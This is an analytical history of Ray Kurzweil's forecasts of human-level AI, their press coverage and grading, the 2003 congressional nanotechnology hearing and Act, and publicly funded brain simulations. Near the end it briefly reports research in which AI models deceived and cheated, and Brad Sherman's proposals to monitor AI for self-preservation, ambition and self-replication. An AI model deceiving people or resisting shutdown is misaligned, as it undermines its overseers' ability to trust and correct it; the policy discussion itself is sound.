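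Kurzweil's 2005 book added a later date, 2045, for what he calls the Singularity, when people merge with machines and become vastly more intelligent. He chose 2045 because he expected the computing power produced that year to be a billion times greater than that of all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* observes that the date seems to come largely from extrapolating hardware and guessing how much of it would transform society. The date also requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to double roughly every five months, from the 10¹⁷ calculations a second he expected in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s.

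In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) kept his forecasts for 2029 and 2045. He calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, with a doubling time of about 16 months. If computing per dollar had doubled every year, as he assumed in 1999, it would have grown about 260,000-fold over those 18 years. He nevertheless wrote that the world had "kept on schedule". That June, a radio interviewer for Science Friday asked him whether 2029 might now be too late a date. He said AI would probably pass the Turing test sooner, but he saw no reason to change his prediction.

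### From fast hardware to human-level AI

Kurzweil's argument begins with the price of computing. By his figures, the computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. He attributes this acceleration to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which engineers use each generation of technology to design the next. He argues that people tend to underestimate the result because they expect change to continue at the pace they are used to. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the then-current rate would take only 25 years.

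Kurzweil extended the price trend to estimate when computer hardware would match the brain, and he expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain itself. In 1999 he proposed freezing the brain of someone who had just died, scanning it one thin slice at a time and assembling a map of every neuron and connection. By 2005 he put more weight on learning how each region works and writing programs that do the same job, as Watts had done for hearing. He expected this to take "about a decade longer" than the hardware, which would put human-level AI around 2030.

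The decade is a much rougher guess than the hardware date. Kurzweil could chart the resolution of scanners and the amount of data they produced, but neither measures how well scientists understand what they see. He reported that the resolution of scanners that work from outside the skull was doubling every year, measured by volume. In 2005 the most common type could distinguish details one to three millimetres across, while a typical synapse is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Resolution would have to improve a thousandfold in each of three dimensions, or a billionfold by volume, which takes 30 yearly doublings. At the rate he reported, such scanners would not pick out single synapses until about 2035. He hoped to get there sooner with microscopic robots inside the brain, and he did not think a program had to reproduce every synapse.

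In 1999 Kurzweil also expected a second route, in which engineers would train large neural networks that learned to read by the 2010s and then absorbed the world's books. This was much closer to what happened. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* credits the advances since the mid-2010s to networks with many layers, an idea from the 1960s that became practical only when computing and training examples were cheap enough. That history supports his belief that hardware was holding AI back, but gives much less support to the ten-year gap, which he had based on brain scanning. His forecast of a $1,000 computer also concerned the compute needed to run an AI system, not to train one.

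Kurzweil expected a machine to overtake people as soon as it matched them, because electronic circuits are at least a million times faster than neurons, and computers can store billions of facts exactly and copy their knowledge to one another.

### How the press told it

In the prologue to the 1999 book, Kurzweil warned that matching the brain's capacity "will not automatically result in computers matching the flexibility of human intelligence", and he called the software equally important. His publisher left this out of the jacket text and promised computers with more memory and computational ability than the brain by 2020, "with human attributes not far behind". Kurzweil blurred the distinction himself a page after his warning, writing that in the 2010s, ten years or more before 2029, it would become increasingly hard to tell the abilities of people and machines apart.

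*'Human' machines*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in March 1999, said that readers should take Kurzweil "very" seriously and that he was "not given to hype". It gave the brain's speed as "about 20 billion calculations per second", but Kurzweil's figure was 20 *million* billion. On his trend, a $1,000 computer would have reached the lower figure by about 2001, putting hardware parity two years away instead of twenty. A description of the book on the Brazilian readers' site Skoob has the same error, so the mistake may have come from the publisher's publicity.

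Other writers were more interested in immortality than in when computer hardware would match the brain. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books described a future in which people keep spare copies of themselves in case they get blown up, and in which "we will become software". *Intelligent Machines* (Zacks, 2000), an interview for MIT's Technology Review, introduced Kurzweil as someone who could tell readers how to scan their minds into a computer and live forever. Kurzweil joked to Zacks that a media frenzy like the one around him happened only "every thousand years".

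Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew a darker conclusion from the forecast. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a cover story in Wired in April 2000, he wrote that he expected human-level computing power in about thirty years and feared he was building the tools for a technology that might replace humanity. He treated the arrival of such powerful hardware as sufficient reason to expect intelligent machines. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies, and Kurzweil opposed the idea. Event organisers often paired the two as pessimist and optimist, but Kurzweil recalled that he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technology was a century away. Audiences heard them debate whether such machines would be good for people, with both men assuming that the machines were coming.

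Some journalists pressed him on the software. In Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, an interview about the 2005 book, a Computerworld reporter told him that reverse-engineering the brain seemed "pretty far out". Kurzweil answered that there were five or six new scanning technologies and that data about the brain was doubling every year.

In February 2011 *Time* put Kurzweil's forecast on its cover, with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". He had chosen 2045 by estimating how much computing power the world would produce that year. A reader who saw only the cover would have thought the forecast was about medicine.

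Kevin Drum illustrated the hardware trend in a 2013 article for Mother Jones, *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?*, by asking readers to imagine filling an empty Lake Michigan, starting with one fluid ounce of water in 1940 and doubling the amount added every 18 months. By 1950 the lake bed holds about a gallon, and by 1970 it holds enough for a suburban swimming pool. Drum chose this lake because its volume, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ fluid ounces, is close to the brain's speed in calculations per second. At this rate, the lake would be full around 2025. As an estimate of the brain's speed, that figure is more than ten times Kurzweil's, but it delays the date by only about six years because the amount doubles so quickly.

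The analogy shows how exponential growth can look like failure for decades and then finish suddenly. It covers only computing speed, but the line under Drum's headline warned that smart machines would "definitely take our jobs, and sooner than you think". The lake analogy also circulated without the rest of his article. A contributor to an internet mailing list, signing as Jed, quoted it as a comparison of computing power with the brain, in reply to a message about Moravec's 1998 paper.

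J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about AI for the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, turned Kurzweil's estimate into a unit. He called 10¹⁶ operations a second one "Kurzweil" of human-equivalent processing power. A "Moravec" was about 3 × 10¹³. Hall also defined a "Minsky" as 10¹¹, the speed of a good personal computer at the time, because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky insisted that existing machines were fast enough. Hall said Kurzweil's figure assumed a simulation of individual neurons. That matches Kurzweil's 1999 calculation, but in 2005 Kurzweil gave 10¹⁹ for that level of detail.

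Kurzweil presented his views to the US Congress in 2003, and his work influenced Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

Later coverage paid more attention to 2029 but described a broader target than passing the Turing test. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reported in 2024 that Kurzweil had forecast in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence "in every domain" by 2029. The Turing test is a test of conversation, though Kurzweil argues that a machine would need very broad abilities to pass it and would have to hide its superhuman ones.

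### Objections and replies

Many people accepted Kurzweil's hardware forecast but rejected the rest. In a talk published as Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers had come to agree that $1,000 of computing would match the brain within about twenty years, but that the software was "more controversial".

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) doubted that anyone could usefully predict when a goal as distant as human-level AI would be reached. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for centuries even the best of them had no idea how far away a proof was. Researchers who face such a problem learn to look for an easier one they would have to solve first anyway. If Aaronson is right, knowing when the hardware will exist does little to help predict human-level AI, because nobody knows how much work will remain after that.

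*Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces Kurzweil's answer, which is that software is improving too. He said that programs have become more complex, programmers more productive and algorithms more efficient, and that reverse-engineering the brain gives researchers a definite plan. His examples show that software gets better, but not how much better it has to get, and the plan depends on brain scanning.

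He has a stronger reply in the record of experts who did give dates. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studies AI and the brain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research. He thought it was at least twenty years away. The next month, Google demonstrated a program that could do it. One case does not prove that experts are usually too cautious, but it does show that an advance may be close even when experts don't know how far away it is.

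Critics also pointed out that exponential trends end. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses him of picking examples that fit his law and ignoring the many technologies that broke it. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips, the trend known as Moore's law, to run out by 2020. He argued that another technology would take over, because computing had already grown exponentially through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before the integrated circuit. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful than the computer he had shared as a student at MIT, and that he expected another billionfold gain within 25 years.

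Kurzweil agreed that growth in computing power must eventually reach a limit, just as rabbits released in Australia multiply only until the land can't feed them. But he calculated that a kilogram of matter could in principle do 10⁴² calculations a second without producing much heat, which is 10²⁶ times his figure for the brain. This shows that physics leaves plenty of room for growth, but not that engineers can sustain the same pace. By his own numbers, the doubling time had lengthened from 12 months to 16 by 2024.

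### Grading the predictions

Kurzweil has rated his own record very highly. By one count he got 102 of 108 predictions right, and by another 127 of 147 (86%).

Stuart Armstrong organised the best-known independent check, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. According to a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, he recruited them through the online forum Less Wrong and a Reddit group about the future. Eighteen people signed up and nine returned grades. Each volunteer worked through the list in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all grade the same statements.

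| Grader | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 30% | 57% |

Armstrong compared these results with both of Kurzweil's own scores and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% was well above chance, because many of the predictions were quite specific. One was that people would link idle computers on the internet into supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But when readers asked how he knew what chance would be, he admitted it was a subjective impression.

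The scores also depend on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil had written that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one grader marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would stay mostly the same. Other readers thought the method was unfair to Kurzweil because volunteers might not know about the latest technology, and because something that arrived two years late counted simply as a miss.

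Seven years later, Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* repeated the exercise with 105 statements from the same book. Forty-six people volunteered and 34 returned grades, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts did worse than his ten-year ones. More than half of the verdicts on the 2019 predictions were "false".

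Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2019 was one of those he got wrong. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* compared the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and ran at 11 trillion FLOP/s, about 1,800 times slower than Kurzweil's figure for the brain. The iMac Pro was a poor choice for the comparison, since graphics chips gave far more computing for the money. But even the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, was 200 times slower than Kurzweil's figure.

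One reader of the predictions for 2019 thought Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but much more accurate about software. Kurzweil had expected computer chips to be made from carbon nanotubes, and nobody was making them. Speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for everyday use, though only in the previous few years, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 from the methods of the time. If that is right, Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate for hardware than for software, even though his critics were most willing to accept his argument about hardware.

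### Did the coverage change what people expected?

There is very little evidence that the coverage changed public opinion. The magazine covers and interviews show that many people could have come across the forecast, but not that they believed it.

Kurzweil cites polls about when other people expect AI to match humans. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that in 1999 about 80% of AI experts thought a machine would pass the Turing test, but not in their lifetimes, and the rest thought it never would. In a 2018 survey, experts' combined forecast for human-level AI was about 2060. He also cites Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, though on the podcast he described its users as AI experts. Their forecast was in the 2040s or 2050s when he began drafting his 2024 book, matched his own date of 2029 by May 2022, and was at one point as early as 2026.

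None of these polls included the general public. Even among respondents, opinion moved towards Kurzweil's date more than twenty years after he first published it, and he attributes the change to progress in large language models.

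## The US Congress and AI that exceeds human capacity, 2003 to 2007

In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. The law requires federal research agencies to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" as one of the field's possible consequences. Eight months earlier, Kurzweil had testified to the House of Representatives that computers in the 2020s would have more computing capacity than the human brain.

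AI came up in a debate about nanotechnology partly because Kurzweil's AI forecast depended on nanotechnology. He expected molecular circuits to replace flat chips and microscopic robots to scan the brain from the inside. Without these advances, both the hardware and much of the software would probably arrive later than he predicted.

### Kurzweil's written testimony

The House Science Committee held its hearing on 9 April 2003, while considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research. Members were already worried about the technology. Bill Joy had warned in Wired of intelligent machines that copy themselves, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had brought the idea to a wider public.

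Kurzweil compared computers with the brain in his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), but not in his spoken remarks, which covered medicine, pollution and self-replicating machines. The comparison appears in a paragraph about the 2020s, where he also predicted that almost any product would cost pennies per pound and that people could stay healthy indefinitely. In the same sentence as the comparison, he predicted that researchers would be completing the reverse-engineering of the brain, which would reveal "the software design of human intelligence". He did not say there whether he meant supercomputers or cheap personal computers, though his 1999 book had predicted that the two would match the brain's hardware capacity about ten years apart.

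Elsewhere in the statement he used the figures from his 1999 book, which put the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. For the roughly six billion people then alive, that comes to about 10²⁶, the figure he gave the committee for all human brains combined. He argued that this total would hardly change, while the capacity of machines was growing faster and faster and would greatly exceed it well before 2050. He also claimed that one cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits would be a million times more powerful than a brain.

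Kurzweil did not want Congress to slow this down. He thought existing safety rules were enough for the nanotechnology of the time, and that a broad ban would drive research underground. He wanted more spending on defences against misuse, and thought it reasonable to set aside money for ethical, legal and social questions, as the Human Genome Project had done with 3 to 5% of its budget.

### Sherman's question

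Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, spent most of his five minutes on intelligence, which he called "the most explosive thing in the universe". He compared the arrival of a more intelligent species to Neanderthals' first encounter with modern humans. After his time ran out, he asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence that surpassed any known human's.

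| Witness | Background | Answer | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor | 26 years | 2029 |
| Vicki Colvin | Chemist at Rice University | 45 years | 2048 |
| Langdon Winner | Political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | "I hope never" | None |
| Christine Peterson | President of the Foresight Institute | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

These answers are weak evidence about when such an intelligence would arrive. Sherman had told the witnesses to "just shout out a number" and to choose one so distant that nobody would hold them to it. He had also just mentioned a forecast of roughly 30 years, which he attributed to Kurzweil, so the others already had a number in mind. Kurzweil was the only one of the four whom the committee introduced as an AI specialist. Sherman's question also covered intelligence produced by genetic engineering, not just by computers.

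Colvin gave the latest date and seemed to put little faith in it. When another member asked her later in the hearing about machines replacing people, she said technology forecasting was "a dangerous game" and that such possibilities were too distant to study with much accuracy. She wanted research money to go to the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment, because people were already using products that contained them.

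Winner objected to the goal itself. He thought the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn that scientists were working towards a successor to the human species, and he asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil replied that the technology would enhance people instead of replacing them, citing Parkinson's patients who already had brain implants. Their disagreement did not depend on how fast the brain computes or on whether the right date was 2029 or 2048.

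Later accounts made the answers sound more alike. The National Science Foundation's summary of the hearing, *House Science Committee*, gave a range of 25 to 45 years. In *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech to a healthcare technology conference, Sherman (2007) described a "consensus" among the experts that in roughly 25 years a computer would pass the Turing test and exceed human intelligence. But only two of the four had given a date close to that, while one had said 45 years and one had refused to name a date. Sherman's question had also not mentioned the Turing test.

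The speech is also unclear about when the 25 years began. They end in 2028 if counted from the hearing, but someone in the audience in December 2007 could easily have counted from that day and arrived at 2032. Sherman kept the phrase when he updated the text in 2013.

### The amendment and the 5 percent

Colvin had asked the committee to reserve part of the nanotechnology budget for research on how nanotechnology affects society. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman, gave one reason to do so: the National Science Foundation had invited proposals for such research in 2001 but received few and funded none. According to a National Academy of Sciences review quoted in the hearing papers, social scientists had been competing for the same money as physicists and engineers, and the panels that reviewed their proposals included no social scientists.

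Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, opposed giving social scientists much of a role. He feared that every invention would have to get past them before it reached the public, and that public panels would give a platform to the people most hostile to the technology. Kurzweil also disliked bureaucracy but thought open debate would help. He believed that a lack of such debate had contributed to Europe's rejection of genetically modified food.

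About three weeks after the hearing, the committee met to amend the bill. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, proposed reserving 5% of the research money. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that the committee rejected the proposal. The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so the reserved share would have been about $118 million. The vote is poor evidence of what members thought about intelligent machines, because much of that money might have gone to subjects other than AI. Bell was interested in the hidden drawbacks of new technologies generally, and Colvin's centre studied how nanoparticles behave in the body and the environment.

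At the same meeting, the committee accepted another amendment from Sherman. According to an announcement carried by SpaceNews, it clarified that research on social and ethical concerns included environmental effects and "the implications of possible development of non-human intelligence". The environmental part fits Colvin's warning at the hearing that funders would take "societal impact" to mean only social science unless Congress said otherwise. Members were thus willing to list non-human intelligence as a research subject without guaranteeing any money for the listed subjects as a whole.

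The full House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that the debate lasted almost three hours and was mostly about the technology's possible effects on society. In November both chambers agreed on a version of the Senate's bill, and Bush signed it on 3 December.

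### What the Act required

AI appears twice in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. Section 2(b)(10) says that the national nanotechnology programme must ensure that people developing the technology consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns. It gives two examples, the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". The programme must do this in four ways:

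- set up research to identify the concerns, and publish the results widely
- require its research centres to include work on them
- combine that work with the technical research as far as possible
- hold regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels

AI appears again in section 5, which ordered a one-time study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies. The Council had to assess whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The Act listed six subjects for the study: self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

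Congress did not define "human capacity", which could mean either computing speed or the ability to think. The Act asked agencies to consider the subject, which they could do without an estimate of the brain's speed or a date when such AI might arrive. Because the Act contains neither, agencies could not tell from it how close such AI was or when to start worrying.

The Act also gave agencies little reason to make AI a priority. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years and set aside no share of it for social concerns. The programme's annual report to Congress must include spending on everything under section 2(b)(10), but need not list AI separately. An agency could therefore have met the requirement with studies of toxic particles alone. It is unclear whether any agency, or the National Research Council, did substantial work on AI because of these provisions. The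 clause was still in the law after Congress amended the Act in 2022.

### How much came from Kurzweil

Several parts of the Act resemble testimony the committee had heard in April. Kurzweil's written statement covered all six subjects on the National Research Council's list: machines that copy themselves, a proposed ban on any that could do so in a natural environment, controls on encryption, the need for defensive technologies, brain enhancement, and human-level AI. The Act also includes citizens' panels, which Winner had recommended.

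Someone who worked on the bill probably drew on the hearing. But Kurzweil was partly describing safety guidelines that the Foresight Institute had already published, and Peterson, its president, was on the same panel. Joy's article had also made most of these subjects familiar three years earlier. The final wording on AI differs from that of Sherman's amendment and reached the President in a Senate bill, so it is hard to say who wrote it.

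Sherman asked the question, proposed the amendment on non-human intelligence and later cited the hearing as his source for the date. But he already knew of the forecast when he asked the question, so Kurzweil's books and the publicity around them may have influenced him more than the testimony did.

Sherman's concern did not depend on computers matching the brain either. He would still have had a reason to propose his amendment if Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed had been wrong by a factor of a thousand. He told The Hill that computer scientists might never make a self-aware, ambitious machine, while genetic engineers were starting with living material that already had both qualities. He asked whether people would play soccer with a 900-pound creature that had two 50-pound brains.

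### From 2007 to Sherman's AI bill

In 2007 Kurzweil's ideas appeared in another congressional document, a Joint Economic Committee study of nanotechnology that cited him and listed "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)" as a stage in the field's development. Kurzweil himself dated the Singularity to 2045. He had given 2020 as roughly the year when $1,000 of computing would match one brain. "And beyond" could include 2045, but someone who read only the heading could have expected the Singularity 25 years earlier than Kurzweil did.

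The study also found little serious debate among policymakers about threats to humanity's survival. More than three years earlier, Congress had ordered the nanotechnology programme to consider AI that exceeds human capacity, but the study found no sign that the order had prompted much discussion in Washington.

Sherman tried to start that discussion in his speech at the end of the year. He recalled that Albert Einstein had written to President Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, only six years before the United States used them. He thought society had far longer to prepare for engineered intelligence, unless it chose to "squander the next few decades". The forecast was useful to him mainly because it suggested there was still time. He wanted philosophers, scientists and theologians to begin work immediately, and his advice would have been much the same whether the true figure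 was 15 years or 45.

He also distinguished between an intelligent machine and an ambitious one, meaning one that wants to survive and acts to ensure it does. His washing machine, he said, did not seem to care if he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. A computer might be extremely intelligent and still, like the washing machine, not care about being turned off. Sherman had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to design computers that were as useful as possible without being self-aware, or at least without being ambitious.

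Congressman Brad Sherman has since drafted a bill based on the same distinction, with advice from Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, describes a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with federal research grants. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent them from setting their own goals. Sherman speaks of spending "a few million" dollars on the problem. Even if that figure is partly rhetorical, it is far less than the $118 million he had wanted for nanotechnology's social effects.

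His office argues for this bill by citing predictions by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years, as well as research in which AI models deceived and cheated. It does not compare computers with the brain. The predictions are close to the 2029 date that Kurzweil gave the committee, but they come from people who are building the systems.

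The office argues that AI companies have no financial interest in this research, so the government must do it. In June 2026 Sherman made a milder proposal in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), asking Congress to declare that the government should work with the leading AI companies on research to control whether AI systems develop ambitions and goals of their own. This "sense of Congress" would be a statement of opinion that would not oblige anyone to do the research or provide money for it.

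## Government-funded brain simulations

In 2008, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began paying IBM to work on chips modelled on the brain. In November 2009, IBM announced that it had simulated a network with more neurons than a cat's cerebral cortex. Public funders in Europe, Japan, China and Australia have since paid for other brain-scale machines and programs.

These announcements usually gave the number of simulated neurons and synapses, and reporters often assumed that a simulation with as many as a brain was equivalent to that brain. Most of the researchers were more careful. They were building brain simulations, which do not have to do anything intelligent, and some said plainly that theirs did not.

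### IBM's cat-scale simulation

DARPA's SyNAPSE programme was meant to produce electronics that could adapt to their surroundings as animals do. IT World Canada put the funding at about $21 million and said DARPA wanted a prototype chip with 10 billion neurons that would take up less than two litres and draw less than a kilowatt. IBM used supercomputer simulations to compare designs before building any chips.

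The team's leader, Dharmendra Modha, wrote on his blog that the network had a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses (Modha 2009, *Archives for 2009*). The largest run had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. It used Dawn, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Modha says in one place that the simulation ran 83 times slower than real time and in another that it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower.

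Three years earlier, the same team had simulated 8 million neurons, or 40% of a mouse's cortex, on a machine with one terabyte of memory. By 2009 the number of synapses had grown about 170-fold, roughly in line with the 144-fold growth in memory. The mouse simulation had run faster than the cat-scale one, at only ten times slower than real time, but it calculated the state of the network every millisecond rather than every tenth of a millisecond.

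The researchers gave the simulation a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo and watched activity spread from one layer of the simulated cortex to the next. Modha found the pattern remarkably similar to recordings from real brains. In other runs the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. It did not learn to recognise the logo. Modha wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat". He said neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks.

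He did predict when the hardware would be ready for a simulation on the human scale. The largest run covered about 4.5% of the human cortex and used a machine that ran at 0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole cortex in real time gives

0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Modha put the requirement at a little over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, with 4,000 terabytes of memory, and extrapolated the trend in supercomputers to predict that such a machine would exist by 2019. Moravec and Kurzweil had used the same method. Modha's figure is about a thousand times the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, but Modha was estimating what it would take to run IBM's program on a larger network. In 2020 the fastest supercomputer, Fugaku, still ran at less than half of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

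The Register's headline *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) would have led readers to expect more than IBM had built, though the article itself described a simulation of a cat-sized cortex. Scientific American's headline *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* continued "and All of the Cat Brain", and the article said that the group had completely simulated the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. But IBM had modelled only parts of the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. The article also gave the human brain 20 billion neurons, which is roughly the number in the cortex alone. IBM's largest simulation had just under 2% as many neurons as a whole human brain.

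### Henry Markram's letter

A few days after the announcement, the neuroscientist Henry Markram sent an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. The Blue Brain project, which Markram led at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, built models of brain tissue that were far more detailed than IBM's. According to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, Markram called IBM's presentation a "scam", a "hoax" and a "PR stunt".

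Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) quotes Markram's technical objection that IBM had used point neurons, each modeled as a single voltage that rises and falls as signals arrive. A real neuron has thousands of branches, and signals can interact on a branch before they reach the cell body. Its membrane also contains many kinds of ion channel, which affect when it fires. Markram said the model left out 99.999% of the brain.

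Modha had not hidden any of this. His own summary describes the neurons as "single-compartment", which means the same thing. The two men disagreed about whether a network of such simple parts should be named after an animal. Markram was right that the name misled people, but his letter does not show that more detail would have helped. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters for what the brain does, and even a network of perfectly realistic neurons would need the right connections. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) described the quarrel as having cast doubt on brain simulation as a whole.

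Markram had made a bolder claim himself in a lecture that year. Scientific American quotes him as saying that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years", and its article *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes how the sound bite spread around the world. Modha and Markram had therefore both given 2019 as the date, Modha for a human-scale simulation running at close to real time and Markram for a simulated human brain, but neither existed by then.

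### One second on the K computer

In August 2013 researchers from Japan and Germany announced what was then the largest simulation of a general network of neurons. *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), a press release from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, gives the size as 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the brain's network. The program used 82,944 processors and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, so it ran 2,400 times slower than real time.

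The researchers wanted to test their software, NEST, and the computer. They connected the neurons at random and did not expect to learn anything about the brain. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) describe the design in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*. In the version that matches the record run, each neuron received signals from 6,000 others and fired 4.5 times a second on average, and random signals from outside the network kept the activity going. Many of the synapses followed a learning rule that made them stronger or weaker depending on the timing of spikes in the two neurons they connected. But the network received only random input, and the simulation covered only one second of activity.

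Even this simple network needed about a petabyte of memory, as much as 250,000 personal computers had. RIKEN thought the number of neurons mattered less than giving each synapse between excitatory neurons (the kind that make other neurons more likely to fire) its own 24 bytes. Simulating learning requires storage for each synapse because the program has to track how each one changes.

UPI (2014) began its story by saying that the computer had simulated "just one second of human brain activity". The story later gave the 1% figure and explained that the run was a test, but its opening could lead readers to conclude that the brain is 2,400 times as powerful as the K computer. The same program would have needed roughly another hundred times as much computing to simulate a network the size of the whole brain. Both numbers measure the computing needed to run this program, not the computing needed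 to think.

Markus Diesmann, who led the work, said that if a petascale computer (at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) could represent 1% of the brain's network, then an exascale computer (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) would be able to represent all of it. He hoped to have one within a decade. His forecast was about the size of the network, and he didn't say that it would run in real time or do what a brain does.

### The Human Brain Project

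RIKEN called the K computer run encouraging news for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched that October. The project planned to put its central supercomputer at Diesmann's institute in Jülich, Germany. It grew partly out of Blue Brain, and Markram was its first leader. The original proposal promised to provide computing infrastructure for brain researchers everywhere and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

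The Human Brain Project started with a budget of €1 billion and had spent around €600 million by the time it ended in September 2023, according to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*. The project's final evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), gives €607 million and describes it all as EU funding. The project's own brochure, *Pioneering digital brain research* (2023), gives the same total but says it includes contributions from partners, so the EU's share was probably smaller.

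An argument about the project's direction broke out within months. In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the European Commission for a review of the project's management and scientific approach, and for an independent steering committee. The project's board agreed to mediation that September, and a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project reported the following year.

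The committee recommended that the project choose concrete goals it could reach in the time available and work on fewer things at once. It also recommended adding cognitive neuroscience, which starts from behaviour and mental functions and works back to how the brain produces them. Markram's approach mostly started from cells and worked upwards. Finally, the committee recommended communicating the project's mission "clearly and faithfully", probably because the public had not understood what the project could deliver.

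The project accepted all the recommendations and changed its leadership. It spent much of its remaining time on EBRAINS, an online collection of brain atlases, data and simulation software that had more than 10,000 users by 2024. The project built most of its later simulations for particular tasks. One controlled a simulated robot hand that turned objects over in its fingers. Another compared activity in the waking brain with activity under different anaesthetics.

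Pipa and four other evaluators, writing for the European Commission, were enthusiastic. They reported that the project had beaten nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. These results show that the project successfully built a shared resource, but the targets didn't measure progress towards emulating the brain's abilities. The evaluators were much more cautious about that progress, writing that work on connecting the activity of cells with behaviour was "still in its early phase". A supercomputer still typically needed several minutes to simulate one second of a large network in cellular detail, so learning and development, which take hours or days even in a living brain, remained out of reach.

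The evaluators also noticed that the Human Brain Project's original proposal had not mentioned AI. By the time the project ended, language models could do things that people had once thought only brains could do, and their developers had built them without simulating a brain. The project tried to apply its findings to AI in its later years, but Pipa and colleagues found this work fragmented and thought it had little direct impact on the applications the proposal had foreseen.

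### Larger machines, 2023 to 2026

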